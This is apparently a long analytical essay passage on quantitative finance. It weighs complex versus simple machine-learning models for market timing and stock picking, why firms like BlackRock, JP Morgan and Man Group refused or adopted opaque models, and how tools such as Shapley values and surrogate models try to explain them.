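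They also object that Nagel found his simple rule by studying what the complex model did. This is partly fair, because a quant in 1960 would not have known to divide by the variance of 15 economic inputs. But the average of the last 12 returns is an old and obvious benchmark, and Guo and colleagues needed only that. Without an intercept, the complex strategy kept some extra return over this benchmark, but at 1.8 standard errors it falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

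Kelly and Malamud also ran a placebo test. They gave the model artificial inputs that moved as slowly as the real ones, and it did not make the same profits. Nagel replied that their artificial inputs had constant volatility, which removes the volatility timing that he thinks produced the profits. When he used scrambled inputs that preserved this timing, the profits remained.

The original paper also argued against the momentum explanation. Its strategy beat an ordinary 12-month momentum strategy, and its most important inputs were those that change fastest, such as last month's market return and the return on long-term bonds. This is some evidence that the model responds to more than the passage of time, but not that it learned how to respond from 12 returns.

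Nobody in this dispute has overturned the theorem, and Nagel agrees that a complex model will often beat a small one that omits relevant inputs. But the market-timing result supports complexity much less than it first seemed to. Guo and colleagues go further and suggest that the standard inputs have no forecasting power at all, which is harder to establish. *Limits To (Machine) Learning* (2025), for instance, treats what a model manages to predict as a guide to the minimum that is predictable, and uses up to 20,000 random features to estimate that minimum.

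### What the simple model would have cost

Kelly and colleagues also fitted a plain linear regression to the 15 original inputs, with the same heavy penalty as their large model. The table shows their results for three training windows.

| Months of training data | Sharpe ratio, linear | Sharpe ratio, 12,000 features | Information ratio, linear | Information ratio, 12,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
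| 12 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| 60 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 120 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.24 |

The simple model's Sharpe ratio was no worse than the large model's. With longer windows, though, the linear strategy mostly earned the return from holding the market, while the large model added more to that return. The large model also lost less in its worst month, 1.2 standard deviations with 12 months of data, compared with 2.4 for the linear model.

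An equal mix of the two strategies had a Sharpe ratio of 0.53. A firm that refused to use the opaque one would have had a ratio 0.07 lower, which means earning $7 million a year less on a $1 billion fund at 10 per cent volatility. But even with 90 years of data, each of these ratios has a standard error of about 0.1, so the true difference could easily be zero.

Penalties mattered much more than model size. Without a penalty, the linear model with 12 months of data had a Sharpe ratio of −0.11 and lost 98 standard deviations in one month. A quant who preferred it because it had only 15 weights would have chosen by far the riskier model.

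### Choosing among thousands of stocks

Many funds choose between stocks instead of timing the market, which gives a model much more data to learn from because each month supplies a return for every stock. *Complexity for the Pricing Kernel* (2025) uses random features to turn company characteristics into as many as 360,000 factors. Each factor is a portfolio that holds stocks according to some function of those characteristics. The paper combines the factors into one portfolio using 360 months of data. The Sharpe ratio on new data rose with the number of factors, and the largest models beat well-known small factor models by a wide margin.

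This evidence is stronger than the market-timing result, and Nagel's analysis helps explain why. He studied the same kind of stock-level model and found that with 12 months of data it, too, would tend towards a momentum strategy. With 360 months, its forecasts can average the later returns of similar stocks from decades of history. The Sharpe ratio was higher with 360 months than with 12, as it should be if the model is learning, whereas in market timing the 12-month window did best.

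Afsharhajari and Li (2026), in *The Virtue of Sparsity in Complexity*, searched 432 million candidate factors with a method that ends up using at most 180 of them. This sparse model had a yearly Sharpe ratio of 3.59, against 3.53 for a dense model that used all the candidates. With fewer candidates to choose from, the sparse model did worse than the dense one, so a short list of factors was enough only after a very large search.

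The model is simple, but it still wouldn't satisfy a trader who wanted to understand the portfolio, because each of its 180 factors is a sine or cosine of a random mixture of company characteristics.

Trading costs could also reverse such a small gap. At 10 per cent volatility, a difference of 0.06 in the Sharpe ratio is worth 0.6 per cent a year. If buying or selling costs 0.1 per cent of the value traded, the sparse portfolio would lose its whole advantage by trading an extra half of the fund's value each month. The margin over small factor models is wide enough to absorb higher costs, but trading costs can still take up much of it for complex models that favour small, rarely traded stocks.

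### When the market changes

Simple models might still predict returns better if complicated patterns fade faster than simple ones. *Financial Machine Learning* (Kelly and Xiu, 2023), a survey generally favourable to large models, lists among the main difficulties that investors learn and trade away patterns that used to be reliable.

Lin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World*, give a condition under which a linear model predicts better than a flexible one. Their result is general and doesn't use market data. Suppose the flexible model has correctly learned a linear pattern and a nonlinear one. The linear pattern then stays the same, while the strength of the nonlinear one changes from 1 to a. The flexible model still assumes strength 1, so its extra squared error is proportional to (1 − a)². The linear model ignores the nonlinear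 pattern, so its extra squared error is proportional to a². The linear model has the smaller error when a is below one half.

Patterns in finance can fade that much. The eight popular factors that Arnott and colleagues cite kept only 41 per cent of their average return after publication. If a nonlinear pattern faded equally, the linear model's error would be 0.17 and the flexible model's 0.35. But a quant who expected some fading could include the pattern at half strength, and the error would be less than 0.01. The risk of fading is a good reason to be cautious about patterns, but a penalty can shrink them without making the model linear. Lin and colleagues also stress that linear patterns can fade.

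Coqueret and Laguerre (2026), in *Overparametrized models with posterior drift*, tested Kelly and colleagues' strategy on separate 15-year periods. Its average monthly return was about 0.5 per cent in 1975–1989 and 7 per cent in 2005–2019, compared with 4 per cent over the full sample. The level of these returns depends on the size of the positions, so only the differences matter. An investor with a 15-year horizon could have had very good or very disappointing results with the same model, depending on the period.

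However, one result in their theory doesn't favour small models. In a ridgeless regression with unrelated features, a change in the true weights raises the error of a model with fewer weights than observations by the full squared size of the change. For a larger model, with c weights per observation, the error rises by only 1/c of that amount. When c is 1,000, the change hardly affects the model, but only because the model had learned about a thousandth of the original pattern.

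### Rudin's argument and noisy returns

Rudin also argues that firms often don't need an opaque model. When the data are well organised and the inputs are meaningful, many models tend to be about equally accurate, and at least one of them is likely to be interpretable. Statisticians call such a group of models a Rashomon set.

This argument seems to apply very well to returns because they are noisy. The noise makes it hard to tell models apart, so many score about the same on past data. For example, the linear regression with 15 inputs scored 0.46 and the model with 12,000 features scored 0.47.

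Models that are "about as accurate" as each other can still differ greatly in profit. For a strategy that trades in proportion to its forecasts, the monthly Sharpe ratio is roughly the square root of R², the share of the variation in returns that the forecasts explain. An R² of 1 per cent gives a yearly Sharpe ratio of 0.35, and an R² of 0.25 per cent gives 0.17. That gap in R², which would matter little in most fields, halves the profit for the same risk.

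Rudin's argument holds only if models that score the same are equally good. With ten years of monthly returns, they are far more likely to score the same because the data are too few to show which is better, so the interpretable model that a firm finds in its Rashomon set may be one of the worse ones. Lin and colleagues add that models with nearly identical results in training can perform very differently once conditions change.

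I don't think this defeats Rudin's argument. A firm that can't measure any difference between an interpretable model and an opaque one has no evidence that the opaque one is worth having, and the interpretable one has other advantages. But the argument can't show that the firm loses nothing by choosing the interpretable one.

### How much data each horizon provides

Nagel explains that using daily or hourly returns rarely makes up for the shortage of monthly data when the inputs change slowly. If the dividend yield is nearly the same all month, 20 daily observations contain about as much information on how it relates to returns as one monthly observation. The amount of information depends on how many different conditions the inputs have passed through, and economic inputs take decades to pass through many.

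Order book features are different because imbalance can reverse many times in a minute. As a high-frequency firm collects more observations, it also sees new conditions, which give a large model more to learn from. The results of Sirignano and Wang fit this explanation. Sirignano's neural networks had plenty of data and outperformed simpler models, while Wang's neural network had little data and did worse than logistic regression at predicting one second ahead.

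For a fund that times the market from month to month, there is no good evidence that a simple, properly penalised model predicts worse. For a fund that picks stocks using decades of data, a small set of familiar factors probably predicts worse, though trading costs will reduce the difference. The loss from using a simpler model is likely to be clearest in high-frequency trading, where a firm can measure it within months and decide whether an interpretable model is worth the money.

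## When firms refuse an opaque model and when they accept one

Some firms have refused to use an opaque model even though it beat everything else they had tested. *The absorption and multiplication of uncertainty in machine‐learning‐driven finance* (Hansen and Borch, 2021) gives the fullest account of why. The research team interviewed 182 people at hedge funds, proprietary trading firms, brokers, banks, exchanges, data vendors and regulators between late 2017 and late 2020, but the study draws mainly on the 45 who were applying machine learning to investment, trading or risk management. The team also observed work in quant funds and trading firms, though outsiders don't get to see the trading code. The researchers promised full anonymity, so nobody can check the interviewees' accounts against what their firms did.

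### Critical model uncertainty

One interview took place at the clearing division of a large European bank. The division settles derivative trades and finances its clients' positions, so it needs enough collateral from each client to cover losses on a bad day. Its quants built a neural network to pick out unusual transactions among the roughly four million a day on the local exchange. If a client that normally trades once a second makes ten thousand trades in a second, the head of the team wants to phone the client and ask whether something is wrong. He said the bank's ordinary statistical models would miss this.

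Hansen and Borch describe the network as absorbing uncertainty, an idea they take from the organisation theorists James March and Herbert Simon. Uncertainty absorption happens when somebody draws conclusions from a mass of evidence and passes on only the conclusions. The people who receive them can't examine the evidence, so they have to trust whoever did. Everyone who relies on a neural network is in this position, including the people who built it.

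Hansen and Borch call the result critical model uncertainty, the inability to explain how and why a model reaches its predictions and decisions. The bank becomes less uncertain about its clients but more uncertain about its own model.

The bank could accept this trade-off because a false alarm leads to one phone call, which is less expensive than a false trading signal. Hansen and Borch found that traders and portfolio managers tend to be uncomfortable with models they struggle to follow, except at a smaller number of firms that are fully committed to complex machine learning. They don't give numbers for either group.

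Twelve of the 45 machine-learning interviewees raised overfitting as a problem they were trying to reduce. The interviews were open-ended, so the other 33 may worry about it just as much. A software developer who used to work at a high-frequency firm in Chicago had seen it hire people to recreate machine-learning strategies that had made money elsewhere. The recreated strategies seldom worked, and he compared them to tossing a coin.

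### Good results that weren't enough

A quant at a large UK hedge fund told Hansen and Borch about a model that had done well in ten years of backtests. "It was the best we had ever done," he said. Senior management refused to trade on it because nobody could explain where the predictions came from.

The managers may have been right to be suspicious, and not only because they had no explanation. The quants' best backtest may have ranked first by luck, and the managers could have corrected for the number of models tried even if they understood none of them. The quant who gave the account doesn't say whether they did.

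A quant at a US hedge fund said of traders and portfolio managers that "they would never put money on something they do not understand". He said many of them studied mathematics or physics but forget it after a few years without practice, so they tend to use simple models. He thought simple models made sense for quants too. He had once priced derivatives so complicated that it was hard to tell how they would behave under stress, and he had the same difficulty with neural networks of ten or more layers. He expected people would always use linear regression because it is intuitive.

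Hansen and Borch also briefly mention that BlackRock and Man Group shelved models that were too opaque to explain. The original news reports show that the two cases were quite different.

BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, shelved two neural networks meant for managing liquidity risk rather than for trading. Liquidity risk is the danger that a fund can't sell its holdings quickly enough at a reasonable price. One network forecast trading volume in the market and the other forecast how much money clients would withdraw. According to Risk.net's *BlackRock shelves unexplainable AI liquidity models*, they beat other models in tests. Stefano Pasquali, BlackRock's head of liquidity research, told a conference in November 2018 that the firm had not deployed them because "the senior people want to see something they can understand". Pasquali had been enthusiastic about the method. In *BlackRock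 to use machine learning to gauge liquidity risk*, he called liquidity "highly non-linear" and therefore a typical use for neural networks.

BlackRock did not give up on machine learning in risk management. *BlackRock, State Street, AB are making AI work in risk* lists BlackRock's risk managers among those who found practical uses for AI, such as checking how easily bonds will trade and finding patterns in operational mistakes.

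JP Morgan went further than BlackRock and withdrew a model that was already running. The bank had used a deep neural network to decide how to place clients' currency orders with as little effect on the price as possible. Risk.net's *JP Morgan pulls plug on deep learning model for FX algos* reports that the bank phased out the network because of its complexity and problems with interpreting the data, and turned to simpler models that are easier to explain to clients.

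### What Man Group did with its model

Around 2012, engineers at Man Group, a London hedge fund firm, had a system that found profitable strategies people had missed, but they couldn't explain its trades. The firm usually moved its most promising ideas from testing to real money within weeks. According to Bloomberg's *The Massive Hedge Fund Betting on AI* (2017), Luke Ellis, then on the executive committee and later chief executive, was sure that "I can't tell you why" would not satisfy big clients when the firm lost some of their money, so he and his colleagues kept the system in testing.

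In 2014 Nick Granger, a senior portfolio manager, gave the system a small part of a portfolio he ran. He then gave it more in stages, and it made money at each stage. By 2015 AI was contributing about half the profits of one of Man's biggest funds, the AHL Dimension Programme, while controlling only a small share of the assets. By 2017 four Man funds with a total of $12.3 billion were using AI, and the clients Ellis had worried about were putting in more money.

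Man Group delayed its model by about two years and then accepted it, which Hansen and Borch's sentence leaves out. The firm accepted the model without a breakthrough in explaining it. In 2017 Ellis said that if you know exactly what a system is doing and why, "it's not machine learning". Granger said he enjoyed not knowing the reasons for some trades, because it meant the system was finding things he didn't know.

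Man had built a track record with the system and set limits on it. Engineers capped its exposure, and a person examined unusual trades before they went through. The firm also had a tool for investigating particular decisions afterwards.

The track record was weaker evidence than it sounds. Two years of results can show, at two standard errors, that a strategy is better than worthless only if its Sharpe ratio is about 1.4 or higher. A worthless strategy has about a one in eight chance of making money three times in a row. Starting small limited the loss from a mistake, but it did not produce evidence any faster, because a strategy has roughly the same Sharpe ratio with $1 million as with $100 million. Ellis accepted that some faith was involved, saying "You have to trust the process."

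It is also unclear how much other firms gained from accepting such models. An index of 12 funds that use AI had failed to beat the S&P 500 since 2011, although it had done slightly better than hedge funds in general.

Man Group has since found a way to use opaque AI without trading on an opaque model. In July 2025, Bloomberg's *Man Group Says Agentic AI Is Now Devising Quant Trading Signals* reported that Man Numeric, the group's quant equity unit, had begun using AlphaGPT, a system that looks through data for ideas, writes the code for a strategy and backtests it. According to Hedgeweek's *Man Group deploys agentic AI for quant signal discovery*, the firm had by then approved several dozen of AlphaGPT's signals for live trading.

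In AI Street's *Inside Man Group’s AlphaGPT*, senior portfolio manager Ziang Fang described the checks on the system. AlphaGPT has to produce a hypothesis and an economic reason before the backtest, and it may not reverse a signal after the results are in. Developers read the code line by line before using it. The investment committee decides whether a signal goes live, and the firm then compares the signal's live performance with the research results. According to WatersTechnology's *Man Group sees alpha-generating strategies from agentic AI*, Gary Collier, Man's chief technology officer, also said that human committees vet the strategies.

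The language models behind AlphaGPT are at least as hard to follow as the system Man kept in testing in 2012, but they produce written rules that a risk manager can read, question and switch off. The economic reason given for a rule is the weak point. Fang describes the model as a researcher who has effectively read every paper, so it may have already learned which patterns made money in the past, and a hypothesis it writes before the backtest may not be a real prediction. Fang lists this kind of look-ahead bias among the problems his team ran into, along with testing too many ideas.

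### Knowing where the money comes from

The UK fund's managers wanted to know where the money was coming from. The argument for this is that a strategy makes money because of something in the market, such as other investors' habits, and that this can end. Unless a firm knows the cause, it can't watch for it to end and will find out only when the profits stop.

Suppose a fund buys shares shortly before index funds have to buy them. If the index funds announce that they will spread their purchases over a year, the fund knows the same day that its strategy will stop working. A neural network might find the same pattern from price data alone, but a fund using it wouldn't know that the announcement mattered and would keep trading.

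This argument requires knowledge of the market, which a readable model doesn't always provide. The rule about the third letter of a company's ticker symbol is easy to read, but nobody can explain why it makes money. Traders who insist on simple models may mistake a short formula for an explanation. The US quant's worry about stress is a separate argument. Knowing how a model will react to a crash requires knowledge of the model itself, and a short formula does help with that.

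If an opaque model has traded live for ten years with a Sharpe ratio of 0.9, its average return is 2.8 standard errors above zero. A worthless strategy would do that well about one time in 450, and there is much less room for selection than in a backtest, because the firm chose the model before the ten years began. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation. The argument for refusing the model still applies, since it could stop working tomorrow. But at 10 per cent volatility on $1 billion, dropping it would give up an average of $90 million a year if it kept working. A model that has stopped working earns nothing on average before trading costs, so noticing late would cost the firm less than that, as long as the model's average return before trading costs doesn't turn negative.

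An opaque strategy with a good record might be worthless or worse. Suppose a strategy gains 6 per cent in 14 years out of 15 and loses 84 per cent in the other, for an average return of zero. About half of such strategies would get through ten years without the bad one, and would appear to have almost no risk. Someone who knew that the profits came from, say, insuring other investors against crashes would not be fooled. This is a better reason to ask for an explanation than the fear that profits will fade. A risk manager might also discover the danger from the fund's positions, such as options it has sold, without understanding how the model chose them.

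Firms can't rely on explanations to know when to stop using a strategy either. AQR, the investment firm that Cliff Asness co-founded, has long bought shares that are cheap relative to measures such as company profits, a strategy known as value investing. A common explanation for its returns is that investors overpay for exciting companies. In late 2019 Asness said it was time to put more weight on value, but the strategy slumped again during the pandemic, according to Bloomberg's *AQR’s Cliff Asness Says AI Has Now Taken Over Parts of His* (2024). By that explanation, cheap shares that become even cheaper are a better purchase than before, so the losses were a reason to buy more. Asness later said, in Institutional Investor's *Cliff Asness Has Steered Hedge Fund AQR Through Not One, Not Two*, that he didn't think he had been wrong about value, and he rejected the industry saying that being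 early is the same as being wrong. He may be right, but his reason for holding value shares would have seemed just as convincing if he had been wrong.

*Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?* (2022) tests more broadly whether returns last longer when they have an explanation. It compares 199 published predictors of share returns with predictors that a computer found by mining accounting data for strong past results. After the original sample ended, the mined predictors kept 51 per cent of their average return, and the published ones kept only slightly more. Economists usually expect a return to last if it compensates investors for risk, but the predictors that peer-reviewed research attributed to risk did no better after the sample ended than their mined counterparts, and perhaps slightly worse.

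This result is evidence against the claim that a pattern lasts longer when there is a reason for it. It is weaker evidence on whether knowing the reason helps a trader notice when the pattern ends, because the study measured average returns in the years after discovery, not how traders responded to news. The predictors are also all simple formulas, so the study doesn't compare readable models with opaque ones.

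A firm can also prepare for a pattern to end without having to detect when it does. Anthony Ledford, chief scientist of Man Group's AHL unit, said in IBTimes' *Hedge fund firm Man AHL cuts through the noise around machine learning* that it is quite hard to make a system switch off when an effect disappears. He found it easier to build one that takes little risk and trades little whenever the effect is absent. He still wanted to understand the nature of the effect, in machine-learning systems as well as in traditional ones.

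The argument for refusing opaque models therefore justifies giving them less money and looking closely at the fund's exposures. It justifies giving them no money only if the firm holds its explained strategies to the same standard and asks how it would know if they had stopped working.

### Firms that judge a model by its results

High-frequency firms in the Netherlands had far fewer reservations when the AFM, the Dutch financial markets supervisor, surveyed and interviewed them in 2022. Between 80 and 100 per cent of their algorithms for trading shares and futures had a machine-learning component. The sample was only four major firms, according to the AFM's summary, *Proprietary traders make large-scale use of machine learning in trading algorithms*, and the AFM warns that the findings don't represent high-frequency trading in general.

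It would be easy to conclude that these firms rank performance above explainability, but the AFM did not report any such ranking. It was the AFM itself that suggested complex models might perform better and be harder to explain. What it found was that most of the firms "were not much concerned" about a possible lack of explainability. They argued that a supervisor should judge any trading algorithm by its output, meaning its orders, cancellations and trades, however it reached them. In their view, an algorithm that uses machine learning is no different in this respect from one that doesn't. They were also talking to their supervisor, which gave them a reason to play down the problem. (The AFM disagreed with them in part, and expects firms to be able to explain why they sent their orders.)

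The figure of 80 to 100 per cent also overstates how many opaque models were in use, because the AFM counted linear and logistic regressions as machine learning along with neural networks. The firms had hard-coded the actions that could follow a prediction, so even an opaque model's forecast could lead only to sending, changing or cancelling an order.

The AFM later surveyed a much wider group, and 323 institutions responded in the first half of 2025. *AI in the Dutch asset management sector* (2026) found that 53 per cent used AI or planned to within a year. The share was 72 per cent among proprietary traders, 62 per cent among fund managers and 43 per cent among investment firms. Of the 170 institutions using or planning to use AI, 80 per cent used software that processes text and speech, and 94 per cent used general-purpose models. Proprietary traders were the group that used AI for trading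 itself. Among those that used AI or planned to, 65 per cent used it to tune the parameters of trading algorithms and 62 per cent to predict prices.

Thirteen institutions reported using reinforcement learning, which the AFM had not found at any of the firms it examined in 2022. The questionnaire covered every kind of use, so these thirteen weren't necessarily using it to trade. The survey can show that AI has spread and that proprietary traders use it differently from fund managers, but not how many firms have risked money on a model they don't understand.

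Christian Borch's *Trading Beyond Understanding* draws on more than ten years of fieldwork in financial markets and, according to the University of Copenhagen's 2026 announcement of the book, more than 200 interviews. Borch writes about "trading automatons", semi-independent systems that generate their own strategies. Previously, people wrote the strategies and computers at most carried them out. The automatons are becoming opaque "even to their designers".

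Borch's fieldwork for the book probably overlaps with the interviews he and Hansen reported in 2021, so the two should not count as independent samples. The article quotes people who refused opaque models or wanted to avoid them and mentions firms committed to such models in passing, while the book is about the firms that build them. Both kinds of firm exist, but the interviews don't show which kind has more money or earns more.

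### Sixteen years or sixteen days

Part of the split comes from how quickly a firm can learn from its own results. By Lo's formula, the standard error of a yearly Sharpe ratio measured over T years is about 1/√T. A strategy whose true ratio is S will therefore, on average, come out S × √T standard errors above zero. It reaches two standard errors when

T = (2 ÷ S)² years.

Even then, the strategy has only a 50 per cent chance of passing the test, because its measured result is as likely to fall below the average as above it. Raising that chance to 98 per cent takes four times as long.

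| True yearly Sharpe ratio | Even chance of passing | 98 per cent chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 years | 64 years |
| 1 | 4 years | 16 years |
| 2 | 1 year | 4 years |
| 4 | 3 months | 1 year |
| 8 | 16 trading days | 3 months |

(At a ratio of 8, the term in Lo's formula that the table leaves out adds about two days.)

*Connecting Sharpe ratio and Student t-statistic, and beyond* (2018) works through an intermediate case, a strategy that has traded for 12 months with a monthly Sharpe ratio of 1, or about 3.5 a year. The 95 per cent confidence interval is 0.21 to 1.79 a month, or about 0.7 to 6.2 a year. One year of trading is therefore enough to conclude that the strategy isn't worthless, but not to tell whether it is ordinary or superb.

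The same arithmetic gives the time a firm needs to notice that a strategy has stopped working. If the true ratio drops from S to zero, it takes (2 ÷ S)² years for the results since the drop to be, on average, two standard errors below what the firm expected. A high-frequency firm with a ratio of 8 notices within about a month. A fund with a ratio of 0.5 needs 16 years, or 64 if the ratio halves instead of dropping to zero.

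The managers of a slow-trading fund have good reason to ask where its profits come from, because they can't tell from the results soon enough whether the strategy still works. An explanation is weak evidence, as value investing shows, but they have little else. A high-frequency firm would gain little from an explanation, because it can run the model for a few weeks and switch it off if it disappoints.

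Asness made a similar point in 2024, telling Bloomberg that "if there's limited data, you still need some economic priors" and that with a lot of data "you sometimes don't". Economic priors are beliefs about what makes economic sense that a researcher holds before looking at the data.

Fast results don't resolve every objection, though. The US quant worried about what a model does in a crash, which a firm can't learn from sixteen quiet days. High-frequency firms rely on other protections against this, such as limits on positions and orders and a short list of actions the model can trigger. The AFM also pointed out that a rival could mislead a model by placing orders it means to cancel. If order imbalance enters the model through ten combinations with other inputs, the firm may take longer to notice the manipulation, because it couldn't tell the cause from its worsening results.

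### Clients, skills and power

How quickly a firm can learn whether a model works does not fully explain which models it accepts. BlackRock shelved two models, one that forecast trading volume and one that forecast large withdrawals by clients. Large withdrawals are rarer, so that model would have taken much longer to prove. But volume forecasts can be compared with actual volume every day, so the quants could have shown within months that the neural network was better. JP Morgan used a neural network to place clients' currency orders and had plenty of data on what each order cost to execute, but it still went back to simpler models.

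Clients are the most obvious missing factor. JP Morgan's replacement models were easier to explain to them, and Ellis delayed Man's system because of what clients would ask after a loss. The Financial Times' *Quant pioneer Martin Lueck warns against handing over trading to AI* quotes Asness as saying that good recent results had helped, but that the approach would probably be "a little harder to explain" in a bad period. He still thought it was clearly worth it. An unexplained loss is more dangerous to a fund than to a proprietary firm because the fund's clients can leave, possibly just before the strategy recovers.

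This creates a problem for the explanation based on speed. The Dutch firms that weren't worried about explainability trade fast, but they also trade their own money. They might be relaxed because they can learn from results within weeks, or because they have no clients to ask what went wrong. The AFM's sample isn't enough to tell which. JP Morgan had both fast feedback and clients, and its case suggests that clients can matter more than speed. A slow proprietary firm that was comfortable trading on opaque models would be stronger evidence that clients matter more, but none of these sources describes one.

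Speed also doesn't explain why Aspect Capital and AQR, both slow traders, disagree about opaque models. Martin Lueck co-founded AHL, which Man Group later bought, and then Aspect, which manages $9 billion. In 2026 he told the Financial Times that he would not put his name or his company's reputation on something when he had "no idea why it took these positions". He had found AQR's Asness persuasive but hadn't changed his mind. AQR was acting on patterns that its researchers sometimes couldn't explain. Bloomberg's *AQR Bets on Machine Learning as Asness Becomes AI Believer* (2025) reported that machine learning powered about a fifth of the trading signals in AQR's flagship multi-strategy fund.

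Simple models don't reassure clients unless somebody explains how they work. Lueck left Man Group in 1995 partly to tell investors more about what drove the trading models. "In those days it was a black box," he said. The models of that time followed market trends, and their builders understood them, but the investors didn't.

The US quant said that firms are also limited by what their traders can follow, which would make a model opaque at one firm and ordinary at another. If so, some refusals are due more to the staff's skills than to the model, and a firm could reverse them by hiring. A former portfolio manager told Hansen and Borch that a model should be transparent enough to show its basic logic, yet complex enough that rivals can't easily copy it. A firm with that aim has a reason to avoid the simplest models, even if its traders prefer them.

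March and Simon argued that people who absorb uncertainty gain power over everyone who works from their conclusions, and Hansen and Borch suggest that machine learning increasingly moves this power to the machines. In their UK example, though, managers seem to have kept it, since a few senior ones were able to veto the best model their quants had ever built. Managers who judged models only by backtests would have to rely on numbers the quants produced. Managers who insist on an explanation they can follow keep the ability to refuse a model. None of the people Hansen and Borch quote gave keeping that ability as a reason for refusing a model, and a manager who had it in mind would be unlikely to tell an interviewer.

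## Explaining a deep neural network after it has made a prediction

JP Morgan replaced its neural network with models that were easier to explain to clients. Other firms keep the network and try to explain it. *Toward a Sociology of Machine Learning Explainability* (Borch and Min, 2022) examines one trading firm's attempt to explain the predictions of its deep neural network.

They found that the attempt involved an interaction between people and machine with both anthropomorphic and technomorphic elements. Anthropomorphic thinking usually means treating a machine as if it were human, and technomorphic thinking means describing people in terms borrowed from machines. A quant might say, for example, that the network "got nervous" before an announcement, or might try to look at the order book as the network receives it, as a list of numbers.

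Borch and Min compare this with companionship between species and call it human–machine companionship. A shepherd can work with a dog for years and learn to predict its behavior well without knowing what goes on in its brain. This resembles the "feel" for a model that Hansen's quants described, which a risk manager can't easily check.

Tung's *Comprehending machine learning explainability* seems to summarise the same study, and describes a high-frequency firm that the researchers followed over time. If they are the same study, the case casts some doubt on the idea that fast feedback makes explanations unnecessary. The firm could presumably have judged its network by its profits within weeks, but it still put effort into explaining the network.

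### Dividing a forecast among its inputs

A firm that wants an explanation it can give to others can use software. The best-known tool computes Shapley values, which come from the study of how people might divide what they earn together. The tool divides the forecast among the model's inputs in the same way.

Suppose a network forecasts the next second's price move in basis points (hundredths of a per cent). It forecasts 0 with no information, 2 with order imbalance alone, 1 with the recent trend alone, and 6 with both. The software adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages each input's effect on the forecast across those orders.

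| Order | Imbalance adds | Trend adds |
|---|---|---|
| Imbalance first | 2 | 4 |
| Trend first | 5 | 1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 3.5 | 2.5 |

The two values add up to 6, as they always must. Only 3 of those points come from the inputs acting separately. The other 3 appear only when both inputs are present, and the averaging splits them equally between the two.

Imbalance without a trend is worth 2 points, but a trader who sees Shapley values of 3.5 for imbalance and 2.5 for trend might assume it is worth 3.5. If a trade costs 3 points, the trader would expect to profit from imbalance alone but would lose money. A second network that added 3.5 for imbalance and 2.5 for trend, whether or not they occurred together, would have the same Shapley values.

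Quants can measure the effect of combining inputs separately from the effect of each input alone. *Beyond the Black Box* (Li, Turkington and Yazdani, 2020) describes a "fingerprint" that splits any model's forecasts into linear, nonlinear and interaction parts. For each input, the method averages the forecast over all the recorded values of the other inputs, which gives a curve. The best straight line through the curve is the linear part, and the curve's departures from that line are the nonlinear part. The interaction part is whatever a pair of inputs adds beyond the sum of its two curves.

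The method can tell the two networks apart. If each signal is present half the time, independently of the other, the first network's average forecast is 4 with imbalance and 0.5 without it, so imbalance moves the forecast 1.75 above or below its mean. Trend moves it by 1.25, and the combination of the two by another 0.75. In the second network, imbalance and trend have the same effects as in the first, but the combination adds nothing.

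Li and colleagues used this method on models, including small neural networks, that forecast monthly returns for pairs of the ten largest currencies. All the models picked up well-known effects and some new ones from nonlinear relationships and interactions between inputs. A person can look through the pairs of inputs when a model has ten or twenty inputs, but a trading model with 1,000 inputs has 499,500 pairs. A signal that depends on three inputs at once also wouldn't show up in any pair.

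### Computing costs

Exact Shapley values require a forecast for every combination of inputs, and n inputs have 2ⁿ combinations. At a million forecasts a second, 20 inputs take about one second, 40 take almost 13 days and 60 take more than 36,000 years. The actual time is longer because a network can't run with an input missing, so the software has to fill each gap many times with values from past data and average the results.

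In practice, the software tries only a sample of the combinations and concentrates on the ones that matter most. According to Risk.net's *The AI explainability barrier is lowering* (2025), the analysis now usually takes minutes, and very complex models take hours rather than days. Sampling leaves some error, but a larger sample reduces it.

An explanation that takes minutes to compute is quick enough for a fund that trades monthly. A firm that forecasts one second ahead will have finished the trade long before the explanation is ready, so it can use Shapley values to review its trades but not to approve them.

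### Copying the network with a simpler model

Shapley values explain one forecast at a time. To describe a network's behaviour in general, a quant can train a surrogate, a simple model fitted to the network's forecasts instead of to the market. The firm trades on the network and shows people the surrogate to explain it.

Bianchi (2025), in *Explainable AI Methods in Finance*, a talk to quants, illustrated surrogate models with a network that predicts a stock's return from more than 100 inputs. The surrogate is a decision tree that uses three of those inputs. It forecasts a gain of 2.1 per cent for stocks with strong momentum and low volatility, and a loss of 1.8 per cent for stocks with weak momentum and a high price-to-earnings ratio.

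The tree has four end points, so it can make only four different forecasts, while the network can make a different one for every stock. Quants can measure how closely the tree's forecasts match the network's, but a close match doesn't guarantee that the tree captures what makes the network profitable.

Suppose the surrogate tree would have a Sharpe ratio of 0.6 if the firm traded on it, and the network's is 0.9. The part of the network's return that the surrogate can't explain must then have an information ratio of at least √(0.9² − 0.6²), or 0.67. That is higher than the surrogate's 0.6, so the surrogate would leave out the more valuable part of the network's trading. If the surrogate earned as much as the network, the firm could trade on the surrogate and drop the network, which is Rudin's point.

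### Bianchi's "false dilemma"

Bianchi, a finance academic at Queen Mary University of London, told the same conference that the choice between simple, explainable models and complex, effective ones is a "false dilemma". Risk committees and compliance staff turn down models that nobody can explain, even when those models do better in backtests. Bianchi thinks firms can now keep the complex model and add an explanation on top. He said there are "no excuses any more", because free software now does most of the explaining, which used to take a specialist.

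He accepts that each tool is imperfect but thinks firms can get models into use sooner by combining several. This seems right but incomplete. The UK fund that refused its best model could not explain where the predictions came from, and Shapley values would have given it an explanation within the day. But managers should also ask whether such an explanation is correct.

### Inputs that move together

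One difficulty is nearly identical inputs, like the 10- and 20-microsecond imbalances with weights of +3 and −2.5 in the regression described earlier. If both inputs equal 1, the forecast is 0.5, but their Shapley values depend on what value the software substitutes for an input it leaves out.

To calculate Shapley values for two almost identical inputs, the software needs a value for whichever input is left out. It can use typical past values, ignoring the other input, which in this example gives Shapley values of +3 and −2.5. Or it can estimate the missing input from the other. Either input then provides almost the same information as both, so each gets 0.25. The risk manager sees two large numbers of opposite sign or two small positive ones, depending on a software setting.

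The first method matches the regression's arithmetic, but in a neural network it relies on forecasts for order books that never occur, such as heavy buying interest over 10 microseconds and none over 20. The network wasn't trained on anything like these, so its forecasts for them mean little. Li and colleagues' fingerprint has the same problem, because it pairs each value of one input with every recorded set of values for the other inputs.

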